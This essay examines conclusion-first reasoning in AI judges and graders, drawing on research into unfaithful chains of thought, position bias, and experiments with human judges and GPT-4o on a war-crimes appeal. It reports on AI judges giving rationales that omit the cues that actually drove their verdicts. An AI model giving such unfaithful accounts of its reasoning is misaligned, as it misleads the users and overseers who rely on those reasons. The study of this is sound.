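# Detecting conclusion-first reasoning in AI judgments and evaluations

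## What conclusion-first reasoning is

Conclusion-first reasoning is stated deliberation that supports a verdict but did not help produce it, because the verdict was already fixed. Suppose a teacher asks an AI grader which of two student essays is better. The grader writes four balanced paragraphs, saying that the first essay is well structured but has weak evidence and that the second has better evidence but a looser argument, and ends by picking the first. The teacher has no complaint about the paragraphs, but the grader would have picked the first essay whatever it wrote in them, because its choice depends on the order in which the teacher pasted the essays in.

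The case is invented, but *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a paper on AI in lesson design, lists a tendency to favour the first option among the known biases of AI judges, along with a preference for longer answers. Position here is a cue, meaning a detail that should not affect the verdict. A teacher who swapped the essays would see the other essay chosen, but one who only read the paragraphs would see nothing wrong, since none of them mentions order.

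This matters because people act on the reasons they are given. A student uses them to learn what to fix or to decide whether to appeal, and a teacher uses them to check the grader's work. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examines what happens when a stated reason is a poor guide. In its example, a language model explained a public housing denial by saying, correctly, that the family's assets were over the limit. But the family also owned a suitable home, which alone was enough to bar it under the same rules, so if it reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again. The stated reason was at least a real ground for the decision, and a reason that played no part in the verdict would be a worse basis for action. As Arunkumar V notes, data-protection law already calls for automated decisions to come with "meaningful information about the logic involved".

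### Models, judges and chains of thought

A language model is a program that produces text one word (or fragment of a word) at a time. It computes each word from all the text so far, including the words it has already produced, and stops when it produces a special stop signal, as *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes. An AI judge is a language model asked for a verdict, such as which of two answers is better or who should win a legal case. An AI grader is an AI judge that scores the work of models or people. The verdict is the final choice, score or ruling, and the rationale is the reasons the judge states for it.

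The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) separates an AI judge's result from its explanation and from any feedback on how to improve the work, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) keeps this distinction. The survey says the explanation allows users "to understand the decision-making process of the LLM", which assumes that the explanation reflects how the judge reached its decision. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), an AI judge can write persuasive explanations that cite features that did not cause its decision.

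Setting up an AI judge takes little more than a page of instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a template that instructs the model to act as an expert evaluator, provides a question and a response, and ends with two blanks, the first for step-by-step reasoning and the second for a score from 1 to 10. A reader of the completed form will naturally assume that the reasoning led to the score.

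A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Developers train some models, known as reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought, which takes more computing power and gives better results on hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares a reasoning model with one without reasoning on a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning began with the answer "sugar cube" and then made each line of the riddle fit, writing that a sugar cube is white but looks dark once it is in coffee. The reasoning model started with the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then gave the correct answer, a coffee bean.

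### Order on the page and order of causation

The sugar cube example is the easy case because the model wrote its answer before any of the justification, so the justification cannot have produced the answer. The same is true of every rationale written after its verdict.

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had a 2023 version of ChatGPT rate news summaries and chatbot replies, and measured how closely its ratings tracked those of human raters. The model was told to give only a score, to give a score and then explain it, or to analyse the text before scoring it. For the coherence of summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.34 with the score alone, 0.56 with the explanation afterwards and 0.64 with the analysis first. For relevance, explaining afterwards did better than analysing first (0.51 against 0.44). Across all the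 qualities rated, Chiang and Lee found no significant advantage for either order.

The model gave each score before explaining it, so the explanation could not have affected the score. Asking for an explanation in the prompt still improved the scores. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to explain its ratings tends towards ratings that are easy to explain, and that these are closer to human ones, but they did not test this. Their result does show that a prompt asking for reasons can change a verdict even when the reasons come too late to affect it.

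A rationale written after the verdict can still be accurate. The model may have assessed an essay's evidence, based its verdict on that assessment, and then reported it correctly. Such a rationale would be faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the verdict, even though writing it did not affect the verdict. A reasoning model may also write a long chain of thought, give its verdict, and then write a short rationale for the user that repeats considerations from the chain of thought.

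Putting the reasons first does not guarantee that they affected the choice. When the essay grader reaches the word that names the winner, it can draw on the teacher's question, both essays and the four paragraphs it has written. It may arrive at the choice in any of three ways, which look the same on the page. It may base the choice on the paragraphs, in which case different paragraphs could have led to a different winner. It may base the choice directly on the essays, or on their order, and not use the paragraphs at all. Or it may have settled on the winner before starting the first paragraph, which is called early commitment, and the paragraphs may favor the winner because the early choice shaped them too.

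*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides evidence that this happens. Cox and colleagues replaced small models' chains of thought with three dots, and in 18 of 20 model-task pairs, at most a fifth of the answers changed. The models had answered these questions correctly, and each question had only two options, so the figure does not apply directly to essay grading.

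Even the coffee bean example is less clear than it looks. The reasoning model's explanation for rejecting the pencil and the candle begins with the remark that they "seem to fit well", which is hardly a reason to reject them. The transcript is adapted from a real response, so this slip may have been introduced in editing. Reading the transcript more closely won't show whether the model chose coffee by comparing the candidates or settled on it from the riddle's first line, with the other candidates having no effect on the answer.

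### The hunch in court

Lawyers were arguing about the same gap a century ago. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas with eleven years on the bench, described how he decided cases. He decided plain cases more or less by rule of thumb. In hard ones, he went through all the material, thought it over, and then waited for a "hunch", a flash of understanding that joined the question to its answer. He specified that he meant the decision itself "as opposed to the apologia for that decision", and on his account the reasoning appears only in the written opinion.

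In one of Hutcheson's examples, a patent case, one side called a device an invention of the highest order and the other called it a mere mechanical advance. Hutcheson told the lawyers that he would give his mind time to hunch it out. When the hunch came, he ruled for the patent. He wrote that he then "so bewordled my opinion in support of my hunch" that both sides accepted the result.

Hutcheson thought that good judges do, and should, work this way in difficult cases. His hunch came after long study of the evidence, so he reached his conclusion before writing the opinion but after examining the case, unlike the essay grader, whose choice did not depend on the essays' merits. Whether fitting reasons to a conclusion is always a defect remains an open question, and Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, still treats a judge's intuition as a skill.

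The lawyer Jerome Frank took the idea further in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1949), first published in 1930. He argued that people usually begin with a conclusion "more or less vaguely formed" and then look for premises to support it, and he saw no reason to think judges are different. His best evidence is a Professor Tulin's study of cases in which drunk drivers had run someone down. Courts in some states, including Georgia, held that recklessness was as good as intent, which let them convict such a driver of assault with intent to kill. Courts in other states, including Iowa, required an actual purpose to kill. But Georgia's penalty for reckless driving was light and Iowa's was heavy, so the two readings of the law led to roughly the same punishment. Frank concluded that the courts had started from the punishment they wanted, which could be seen only by comparing states and not from any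 single opinion.

Frank also limited the claim. Someone who cannot find acceptable premises for a conclusion will give it up and try another, unless that person is "arbitrary or mad". Legal rules help a judge check a hunch and sometimes suggest one. On this view, reasons can still affect which conclusion a person settles on in conclusion-first reasoning, because the person may drop a conclusion after failing to find support for it.

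All this is weak evidence about court judges in general. Frank reasoned largely from how ordinary people think, and experiments on judges came later, from other researchers. Hutcheson relied on his own account of how he decided, though he admitted that once a case is over, the way to the decision "becomes wholly lost to view".

### Misreported causes and wanted conclusions

Psychologists later asked how far such accounts can be believed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people often cannot say what caused their own judgments. In one study, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. No one mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer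 brought it up. The essay grader's case is the same except for the side favored.

In another of their studies, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, and said these traits had made them like him less. But the traits were essentially the same in both versions, so the students had apparently found them irritating because they disliked him. A rationale that lists an essay's flaws as grounds for a low score could reverse cause and effect in the same way.

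Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by picking a plausible cause, not by looking inward and observing the real one. Their reports are therefore correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but not when it is something like position on a table. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies give no error rate for everyday life. Other researchers have replied that verbal reports are usable data under stated assumptions about how people produce them. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, applies both points to language models that explain human choices, and argues that a plausible rationale is evidence that a model can write rationales but does not establish what caused the decision.

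Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes people who want a particular answer from people who only want to be accurate. The people at the stocking table were not in the first group, since none of them wanted the right-hand pair to win. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, build a theory of why their character suits academic work, and feel that the evidence led them there. Kunda argues that such people try to be rational. They look for a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble one. They do not notice that with a different wish they would have searched their memory differently and might have justified the opposite conclusion.

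Kunda's limit resembles Frank's. If people keep a conclusion only when they can make a respectable case for it, the rationales others read will mostly be respectable, whether or not the reasoning came before the conclusion. This makes conclusion-first reasoning hard to detect from rationales, especially when the question is close. *Empirical evidence*, an Open University course page on judging, notes that bias is harder to spot in hard cases, where reasonable judges might have gone either way. Two essays of nearly equal merit are such a case, and a fluent grader could write four good paragraphs in favor of either.

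An AI judge can fit the definition of conclusion-first reasoning without wanting anything, because the definition concerns only what caused the verdict. Still, one finding that Kunda reviews has a parallel in Chiang and Lee's experiment. People were less swayed by what they read first if they were told, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgments. Telling them after they had seen the evidence, just before they gave their judgments, made no difference.

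## Choosing which claim to test

Someone who says that a model "rationalized" its verdict may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own test. The word "faithful" is also ambiguous. An earlier study reported a faithful reasoning rate of 39% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, while two methods in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) gave rates of 74.8% and 94.8%. According to the paper, these figures measure different things that are all called faithfulness, so they do not contradict each other.

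### Four claims about one verdict

The essay grader from earlier wrote four paragraphs about two essays and picked the first one. Each claim is about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

A grader that committed to its choice early would have named the same essay if the teacher had stopped it before the first paragraph and asked for an answer.

The claim that a grader didn't use its written reasons means that it would still have picked the first essay if someone had rewritten those reasons to favor the second and then let it finish.

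An unstated cue is one that influenced the verdict but isn't mentioned in the rationale. Essay order is an example here, because if the teacher had pasted in the essays in the other order, the grader would have picked the other essay and still not mentioned order.

A grader shifts its criteria when it chooses standards to fit the winner it has already picked. Here, the grader wrote that structure matters more than evidence, and the first essay had the better structure. If that essay had been stronger on evidence instead, the grader would have ranked evidence above structure and still picked the first essay.

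Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness in a partly similar way. They require that the stated steps matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on them, and that the account omits no critical cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but are less strict about this because a model can reason incorrectly. A bad argument is therefore poor evidence for any of the four claims, since the grader may have actually used it to reach the verdict.

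### One claim without the others

A judge can settle on an answer before it reasons and still change that answer if the reasoning points the other way. In one task, Cox and colleagues asked small models to decide whether a statement about a historical event contained an anachronism. The models mostly kept their answers when dots replaced their reasoning, so they had an answer before they reasoned. But when the researchers substituted a misleading chain of thought, every model changed more than half of its answers.

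A model's stated reasons can also go unused when it did not commit to an answer early. Barez and colleagues describe a model working out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model wrongly writes that the third side is 16, then a few lines later adds the correct 13 without mentioning the change. The stated 16 did not produce the answer of 30, but this does not show that the model chose 30 at the start, because it may have worked out the 13 along the way.

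An unstated cue doesn't have to fix the answer at the start, either. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can tilt the many small choices a model makes as it reasons, such as which fact to bring up next, one by one while each step still looks plausible. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They added a cue to multiple-choice questions, either a statement that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer or metadata containing that answer. In cases where a model switched to the suggested answer, they tracked its confidence in that answer after each reasoning step.

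In some small models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, confidence in the suggested answer rose as the reasoning went on, although the text never acknowledged the cue. In the reasoning models, that confidence was high from the beginning and stayed roughly level, even when the text openly credited the cue. Early commitment and failure to mention the cue can therefore each occur without the other. These results come from two cues and a set of multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often this happens in grading.

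A grader can shift the criteria without being influenced by an irrelevant cue. For example, it might prefer the first essay after a careful reading, then inflate the importance of whatever that essay does well. Conversely, a teacher can fix the criteria and their weights in advance and still reach a verdict that depends on order, because order can affect the score on each criterion. *Faithful or Fabricated?* similarly points out that requiring a judge to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding can give it more places to rationalize, unless something also fixes the evidence it cites under each heading.

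| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence often mistaken for support |
|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | The judge gives the same verdict when made to answer before writing any reasons | The verdict appears above the reasons, although the judge may have reasoned in an earlier chain of thought |
| Unused reasons | The verdict stays the same after someone rewrites the reasons to favor the other side | The judge has the same answer before and after reasoning |
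| Unstated cue | The verdict changes when only the cue changes, and the reasons do not mention the cue | The reasons do not mention the cue, which may have had no effect |
| Shifted criteria | The judge ranks the same criteria differently when the candidates trade strengths | The judge stresses different criteria in two cases that may really call for different ones |

An unchanged answer is especially easy to overinterpret. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a model may consider the alternatives and then return to its first choice. In that case, the reasoning was a real check, because a different result could have changed the answer.

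The claims also differ in how much of the rationale a reader can still use. Barez and colleagues call a rationale that conceals a cue actively misleading, because it describes a decision process the model did not use. They are more lenient about a model that took an unreported shortcut to the right answer. Its account is incomplete but not false, and can be useful once validated.

### What an argument adds to a verdict

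Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) gives the reason for caring about conclusion-first reasoning. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one holds a diamond. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with true signs in favor of B, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds, and leaves out signs that favor A. A second person, who is merely curious, first lists the signs on both boxes, then works out a probability and writes it at the bottom.

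The two sheets may look much alike, but only the curious person would have written a different conclusion if the boxes had carried different signs. The arguer's conclusion is evidence of who paid more.

Suppose an AI judge is right half the time and produces a convincing argument for 80% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 200 verdicts, 80 of the 100 right ones and 30 of the 100 wrong ones would come with a convincing argument. Seeing such an argument should therefore raise a reader's confidence in the verdict from 50% to 80/110, or about 73%. The general rule is to multiply the odds that the verdict is right by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the argument if the verdict is right divided by its probability if the verdict is wrong. Here the starting odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so the new odds are about 2.7 to 1, which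 is the same as 73%.

Now suppose the judge can write a convincing argument for 80% of its right verdicts and 80% of its wrong ones. The ratio is then 1, so confidence stays at 50%, even though the argument may read just as well.

Most judges probably fall between these two, since a wrong verdict is often harder to defend. A judge that could defend 60% of its wrong verdicts and 80% of its right ones would move the reader to 57%. Shifting criteria bring the ratio closer to 1. A commenter on *The Bottom Line* wrote the method as a short program that checks whether the arguments collected so far favor the preferred conclusion. If they do not, it adds another from a biased sample, resets the weight of every argument to suit that conclusion, and checks again. Such a program will nearly always find a case for its conclusion.

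*What Evidence Filtered Evidence*, Yudkowsky's follow-up, applies the same idea to a coin. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. What this is worth depends on how the speaker picked those flips:

- If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the probability that the coin favors heads rises to 89%.
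- If the speaker looked through the results for any three heads to report, it rises only to about 59%, because even a coin that favors tails will usually supply three.
- If the speaker was reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability falls to 6%.

A verdict may be good evidence even when the argument for it adds nothing. On the anachronism questions, the larger Gemma model that Cox and colleagues tested was right 87.4% of the time without reasoning and 87.8% with it. A reader who knew this should start with about 87% confidence in the model's verdict, and a rationale with a likelihood ratio of 1 would not change that. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, emphasizes judging how good the process that picked the conclusion is, whether that process was physics, a mother's advice or a Ouija board.

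Yudkowsky also warned readers against using the idea to dismiss any conclusion they dislike, because a clever arguer's conclusion can still be true. If the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

Commitment can also be partial. Another commenter imagined someone who starts with a tentative figure of 65, reasons about it, and ends at 55, when an unbiased person would have reached 45. A test that checked only whether the answer had changed would miss this, even though the first figure left the final one ten points too high.

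### Discovery and justification

Many legal theorists would reply that it does not matter how a judge reached a ruling if the reasons given support it. They distinguish discovery, which is how the judge reached the decision, from justification, which is how the judge defends it in public. The distinction became more influential with Richard Wasserstrom's *The Judicial Decision* (1961). As Silveira (2014) recounts in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, Wasserstrom used it to reconcile realists such as Frank with the formalists they attacked, who described legal reasoning as deduction from rules. The realists had been studying discovery, and the formalists had been studying justification.

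Wasserstrom imagines a scientist who writes a thousand chemical combinations on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and announces it as a vaccine against cancer. This is a ridiculous way to choose a vaccine, but it doesn't affect whether the vaccine works, which has to be tested. In this analogy, an AI judge's early commitment to a verdict would correspond to drawing the slip, and its rationale would correspond to testing the vaccine.

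This is a strong objection, and it is right about the vaccine. A useless vaccine would probably fail its trial, so the trial has a high likelihood ratio. A rationale can provide similar evidence only if readers would notice when its reasons don't support the verdict.

A commenter on *The Bottom Line* observes that a clever arguer cannot sabotage a mathematical proof that a machine can check. If true theorems come with such a proof 80% of the time and false ones never do, seeing a proof raises a reader's confidence in the theorem from 50% to 100%, regardless of why its author first believed it. Likewise, anyone can redo the sums for the triangle, and then it doesn't matter whether the model guessed the perimeter first.

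The essay rationale is harder to check. The teacher can confirm that the first essay is well structured and that its evidence is thin, but she cannot tell from the rationale whether structure should outweigh evidence, or whether the grader looked as hard for flaws in the first essay as in the second. She could reread both essays and weigh everything herself, but then she would hardly need the grader. Courts reduce this problem by hearing two sides, each with a motive to bring up what the other leaves out, whereas an AI judge writing a single rationale has no opponent to do this.

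Frank's drunk-driving cases also weigh against the objection. A reader who checked only whether the reasons supported the ruling could have approved both the Georgia and Iowa opinions and missed the influence of the punishment.

Even a reason that readers can check in full may not tell them what they need to know. The family that was refused public housing was given a true reason that justified the refusal, but it didn't help them reapply. Arunkumar V had three AI judges rate explanations of denials that had several grounds. The judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the stated reasons were true, which is the question that matters for justification. They were also asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, which is what someone planning their next step needs to know. On that question, two judges separated good explanations from bad ones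 well, scoring 0.97 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the third scored 0.67.

Legal theorists disagree about the split. Silveira reads Ronald Dworkin as holding that in very hard cases, where people deeply disagree, we should assess whether the decision-maker reached the decision responsibly. That is a question about discovery, and Silveira adds that Dworkin offers no real tools for answering it. Many judges also believe that having to write an opinion disciplines their decisions, which could be true only if writing sometimes changes the ruling. Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, questions the assumption that the change is always for the better.

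Early commitment is mostly harmless when a question is easy and has a known answer. A model that already knows the answer gains little by deriving it again, and Cox and colleagues note that doing so would waste limited computing power. The user also loses little, because someone can check the early answers against the known ones and measure how often they are right. Early commitment becomes a problem when the first belief is wrong, because the model may then invent a premise to support it.

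Discretionary questions, such as which of two nearly equal essays deserves a prize, have no answer key, so nobody can measure how good the early verdict is. A fluent grader can defend either essay, so its argument is little evidence for its verdict (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and a small bias from presentation order or a label may decide the winner. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning left answers unchanged mostly where the model's initial belief was strong, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where that belief was weak. An auditor who looked only for answers that reasoning never changes could therefore put most of the effort into the questions where rationalizing does the least harm.

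## How experiments on human judges separate causes from stated reasons

Court judges usually deny that their feelings about the people in a case affect how they rule. At her US Supreme Court confirmation hearing, Elena Kagan told senators that "it's law all the way down". Robert Satter, a trial judge in Connecticut, wrote that he clearly did not decide cases by which party he liked more. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) quote these and many other denials, and doubt them. The judges may well be sincere, but perhaps so were the passers-by who wrongly told Nisbett and Wilson that the position of the stockings had not mattered.

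Judges' written opinions cannot establish what caused their rulings, so experimenters vary the suspected cause themselves. They prepare two versions of a case file that differ only in a fact the law treats as irrelevant, and randomly assign each judge one version. Random assignment makes the two groups of judges alike on average in experience, politics and temperament. If the groups' rulings differ by more than chance would explain, the irrelevant fact caused the difference. The experimenters also search the judges' written reasons for any mention of that fact.

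Wistrich and colleagues tested for an unstated cue in six experiments with real judges, on subjects from medical marijuana to credit card debt. Their results suggest that judges cannot set aside their feelings about litigants.

### One appeal, two defendants

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war-crimes appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the real case, the tribunal tried Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, for supporting Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes, but the appeals court overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

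Posner and Saran (2026) later gave the same case to language models, and *Judge AI*, their paper, describes the materials in detail. Each of the 31 judges played a member of the appeals court, voted to affirm or reverse the conviction, and explained the vote in a short paragraph. On a computer, they could open a statement of agreed facts, a brief from each side, the tribunal's statute, an earlier appeals decision and the roughly 164,000-word trial judgment.

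Spamann and Klöhn replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The experimenters also varied the precedent. Half the judges received one holding that aiding and abetting does not require specific direction, which favors affirming the conviction, and the other half received one holding that it does, which favors reversal. Neither precedent was binding, but a judge who cared about consistency would normally give it some weight. Each judge saw one of the four combinations of defendant and precedent.

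The judges affirmed Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. The precedent had no detectable effect, though law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected it to matter more than the defendant. The gap between the defendants was widest among judges whose precedent favored affirming. The differences that Posner and Saran report imply that all of these judges affirmed Vuković's conviction, but only 40% affirmed Horvat's.

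The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, the statute and policy, but none mentioned the defendant's character. A judge who sympathizes with Horvat may come to find his lawyers' argument more convincing and then report that argument in good faith, so the judges were not necessarily hiding anything.

Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students, who followed the precedent and showed no detectable response to the defendant's character. Like the judges, the students did not mention sympathy in their reasons, so someone who had only both groups' opinions could not tell which group the defendant had swayed.

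With only about eight judges for each version of the case, the estimates are rough. Posner and Saran's regression, which uses a corrected version of the data, estimates the gap between the defendants at 35 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 61). It estimates the precedent's effect at 15 points in the wrong direction, but the interval extends to 11 points in the right direction, so "no detectable effect" does not rule out a modest one.

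Three judges voted to reverse but wrote paragraphs arguing for affirming. Spamann and Klöhn treated the votes as slips and corrected them. That is reasonable, but it means they relied on the written reasons to determine what about a tenth of the sample had decided.

Posner and Saran also question whether the defendant's character was legally irrelevant. A judge could take later remorse as a sign that Horvat had lacked a guilty state of mind during the war, which would matter to his guilt. But no judge wrote this, and a judge who thought it a proper legal argument would have had little reason to leave it out. The two defendants also differed in nationality, not only in remorse and later conduct, so the experiment shows that these differences together affected the rulings, but not which of them did.

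The result also doesn't show for certain whether the choice of defendant changed any one judge's vote. If the 45-point gap were exact, at least 45 of every 100 judges would have voted differently with the other defendant. But many of those who affirmed Vuković's conviction would have affirmed Horvat's too, and nobody can tell which ones.

### Judges who resisted, or seemed to

Political loyalties may also influence judges, but the evidence on this is more favorable to judges. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan and colleagues (2016) gave problems about how to interpret a statute to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The judges, like the public, split along cultural lines over issues such as climate change and marijuana legalization. The public's answers to the problems varied with their cultural values, but the judges' and lawyers' answers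 did not. The law students were only modestly less biased than the public.

Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from identity-protective cognition, the tendency to process information in ways that suit their own group. They limit this conclusion to decisions that involve legal reasoning, because the judges they studied were as divided as other people on climate change.

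In the war-crimes appeal experiment, sympathy swayed the judges but not the students. In this one, cultural values swayed only the students, so neither group is simply more objective. A judge who resists one kind of irrelevant influence may give way to another, so resistance to one cue is weak evidence of resistance to the next.

Sympathy itself had no clear effect in a later and more ordinary case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, registered their plan in advance and gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied in a car accident suit. Posner and Saran (2026) describe the case file in *Silicon Formalism*. Beatrice Parker was severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving, and a court had put her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judges had to choose between Kansas law, which capped such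 damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which had no cap.

The right answer depended on where Parker had sued. Wyoming courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both friends lived. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which party deserved more sympathy. The friends always lived in the state where the accident had not happened. A party might be a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another.

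The judges followed the law 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law mattered, and no evidence of a sympathy effect.

This null result doesn't rule out a large effect of sympathy. In Posner and Saran's regression on the same data, the judges were 21 percentage points more likely to apply the cap when the sympathetic party was the defendant, who stood to gain from it. The 95% confidence interval runs from -9 to 52 points. It includes zero, so chance could explain the difference. But it also includes the 35 points estimated for the war-crimes appeal, so the two experiments may not conflict.

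Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were reluctant to leave an injured person with a third of her damages, whether or not they liked her. Only 31% of the judges chose Kansas law, which caps damages, although it was the correct choice for 46%. The file described Parker's injuries in gruesome detail and stated what she would receive under each state's law, but most opinions do not mention what the cap would cost her. If this explanation is right, the judges had an unstated reason, but not the one the experiment was designed to test. The evidence is only suggestive, because the interval around the judges' preference for Nebraska law just reaches zero.

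The 52% figure also depends on what counts as following the law. Under South Dakota's standard, judges should consider where the injury happened and where the parties' relationship was centered, as well as where the parties lived. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental, the inherited property and Parker's medical treatment were all in Kansas. Klerman and Spamann's scoring counts this as an error, but Posner and Saran are not sure it was one.

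### What judges open and when they change their votes

Experimenters can also record how judges work through a case file. In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann and colleagues had 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States decide an international criminal appeal and set a prison sentence. A computer logged each judge's use of the briefs, the facts, the trial judgment, the statute and the precedent.

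A log of this kind can rule out some explanations. A judge who never opened the precedent cannot have been following its text, although the briefs may have described what it held. If the judge did open it, the log doesn't show whether they read it to reach a decision or to find support for one they had already made.

The experiment also randomized the precedent, the defendant's character and an anchor, which was a short, medium or long sentence that might pull the judge's own sentence towards it. Even with nearly ten times as many judges as in the first war-crimes study, Spamann and colleagues could barely detect an effect of precedent. They estimated that precedent had a smaller effect than the defendant's irrelevant traits or the anchors, and the data ruled out its effect being much larger than theirs. The judges' written reasons and use of documents differed between countries, but not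 between common-law systems, which traditionally give past decisions more authority, and civil-law systems, which are based on legal codes.

US Supreme Court justices vote twice in each case, which lets researchers study real decisions in progress. *Fluidity and Coalition Sizes on the Supreme Court* (Brenner, Caporale and Winter, 1996) compares the vote in a secret conference with the vote when the Court announces its decision. In the conference, the chief justice speaks and votes first, and the others follow in order of seniority (Black and Johnson, 2018, *Behind the Velvet Curtain*). The conference votes are not binding. Only the nine justices may attend, so researchers depend on the notes and voting records that retired justices leave behind.

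Political scientists call a change between the two votes "fluidity". Black and Johnson quote rates for the Burger Court (1969–1986) from Maltzman and Wahlbeck's *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court* (1996). At least one justice switched in 36.6% of cases, and justices switched 7.5% of their votes. If each of nine justices had switched independently at that rate, at least one would have switched in about half of all cases (1 − 0.925⁹ ≈ 0.50). The lower observed figure means that switches clustered, with several justices switching in some cases and none in most.

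More than nine in ten votes therefore stayed the same after the conference. As with a model that returns to its first answer, this does not show that the later reasoning had no effect. The justices had also already read the briefs and heard the lawyers before they first voted.

A changed vote is just as hard to interpret. Maltzman and Wahlbeck found that justices switched mainly for strategic policy reasons, and only occasionally because they were uncertain about the case or under institutional pressure. A justice may, for instance, join a majority to influence what its opinion says. Brenner and colleagues found that switching tended to enlarge the majority and often made the decision unanimous.

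Older court records are consistent with this. In *Inside the Taft Court*, Cushman studied 117 major cases from the 1920s. The most common vote change by far was from dissenting or passing at conference to joining the majority. In *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court* (2016), Cushman attributes frequent switching in 62 major decisions of the 1930s partly to a norm that justices who lost at conference should accept the result. A justice who follows that norm changes their vote without being persuaded by an argument. The Taft Court's published opinions also made some justices, including Oliver Wendell Holmes, look more favorable to civil rights and liberties than they had been in their conference votes.

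The same private records contain some of the better evidence that law does constrain judges. Cushman reports that by 1925, five justices thought a 1923 decision striking down a minimum wage for women had been wrong, but it survived because four of them followed it as precedent. Black and Johnson cite a study of nine cases in which 83% of the justices' comments in conference mentioned precedent. Those comments are still stated reasons, but the justices made them privately to colleagues, with no public to impress.

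### The same cases given to language models

Posner and Saran gave the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The trial judgment and precedents were too long to include in full with the other materials, so they had the model summarize those documents first. They ran each of the four versions of the appeal 25 times, allowing some randomness in the output, and asked each time for a verdict and a one-paragraph rationale.

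Across these 100 runs, GPT-4o affirmed about 22 percentage points less often when the precedent favored reversal. The defendant's character made no statistically significant difference. The table combines these results with Posner and Saran's count of what the judges, the students and the model cited.

| | Federal judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did precedent affect verdicts? | Not detectably | Yes | Yes |
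| Did the defendant's character affect verdicts? | Yes | Not detectably | Not detectably |
| Rationales that mention precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
| Rationales that mention the statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
| Rationales that discuss policy | 16% | 63% | 0% |
| Rationales that mention sympathy | None | None | None |

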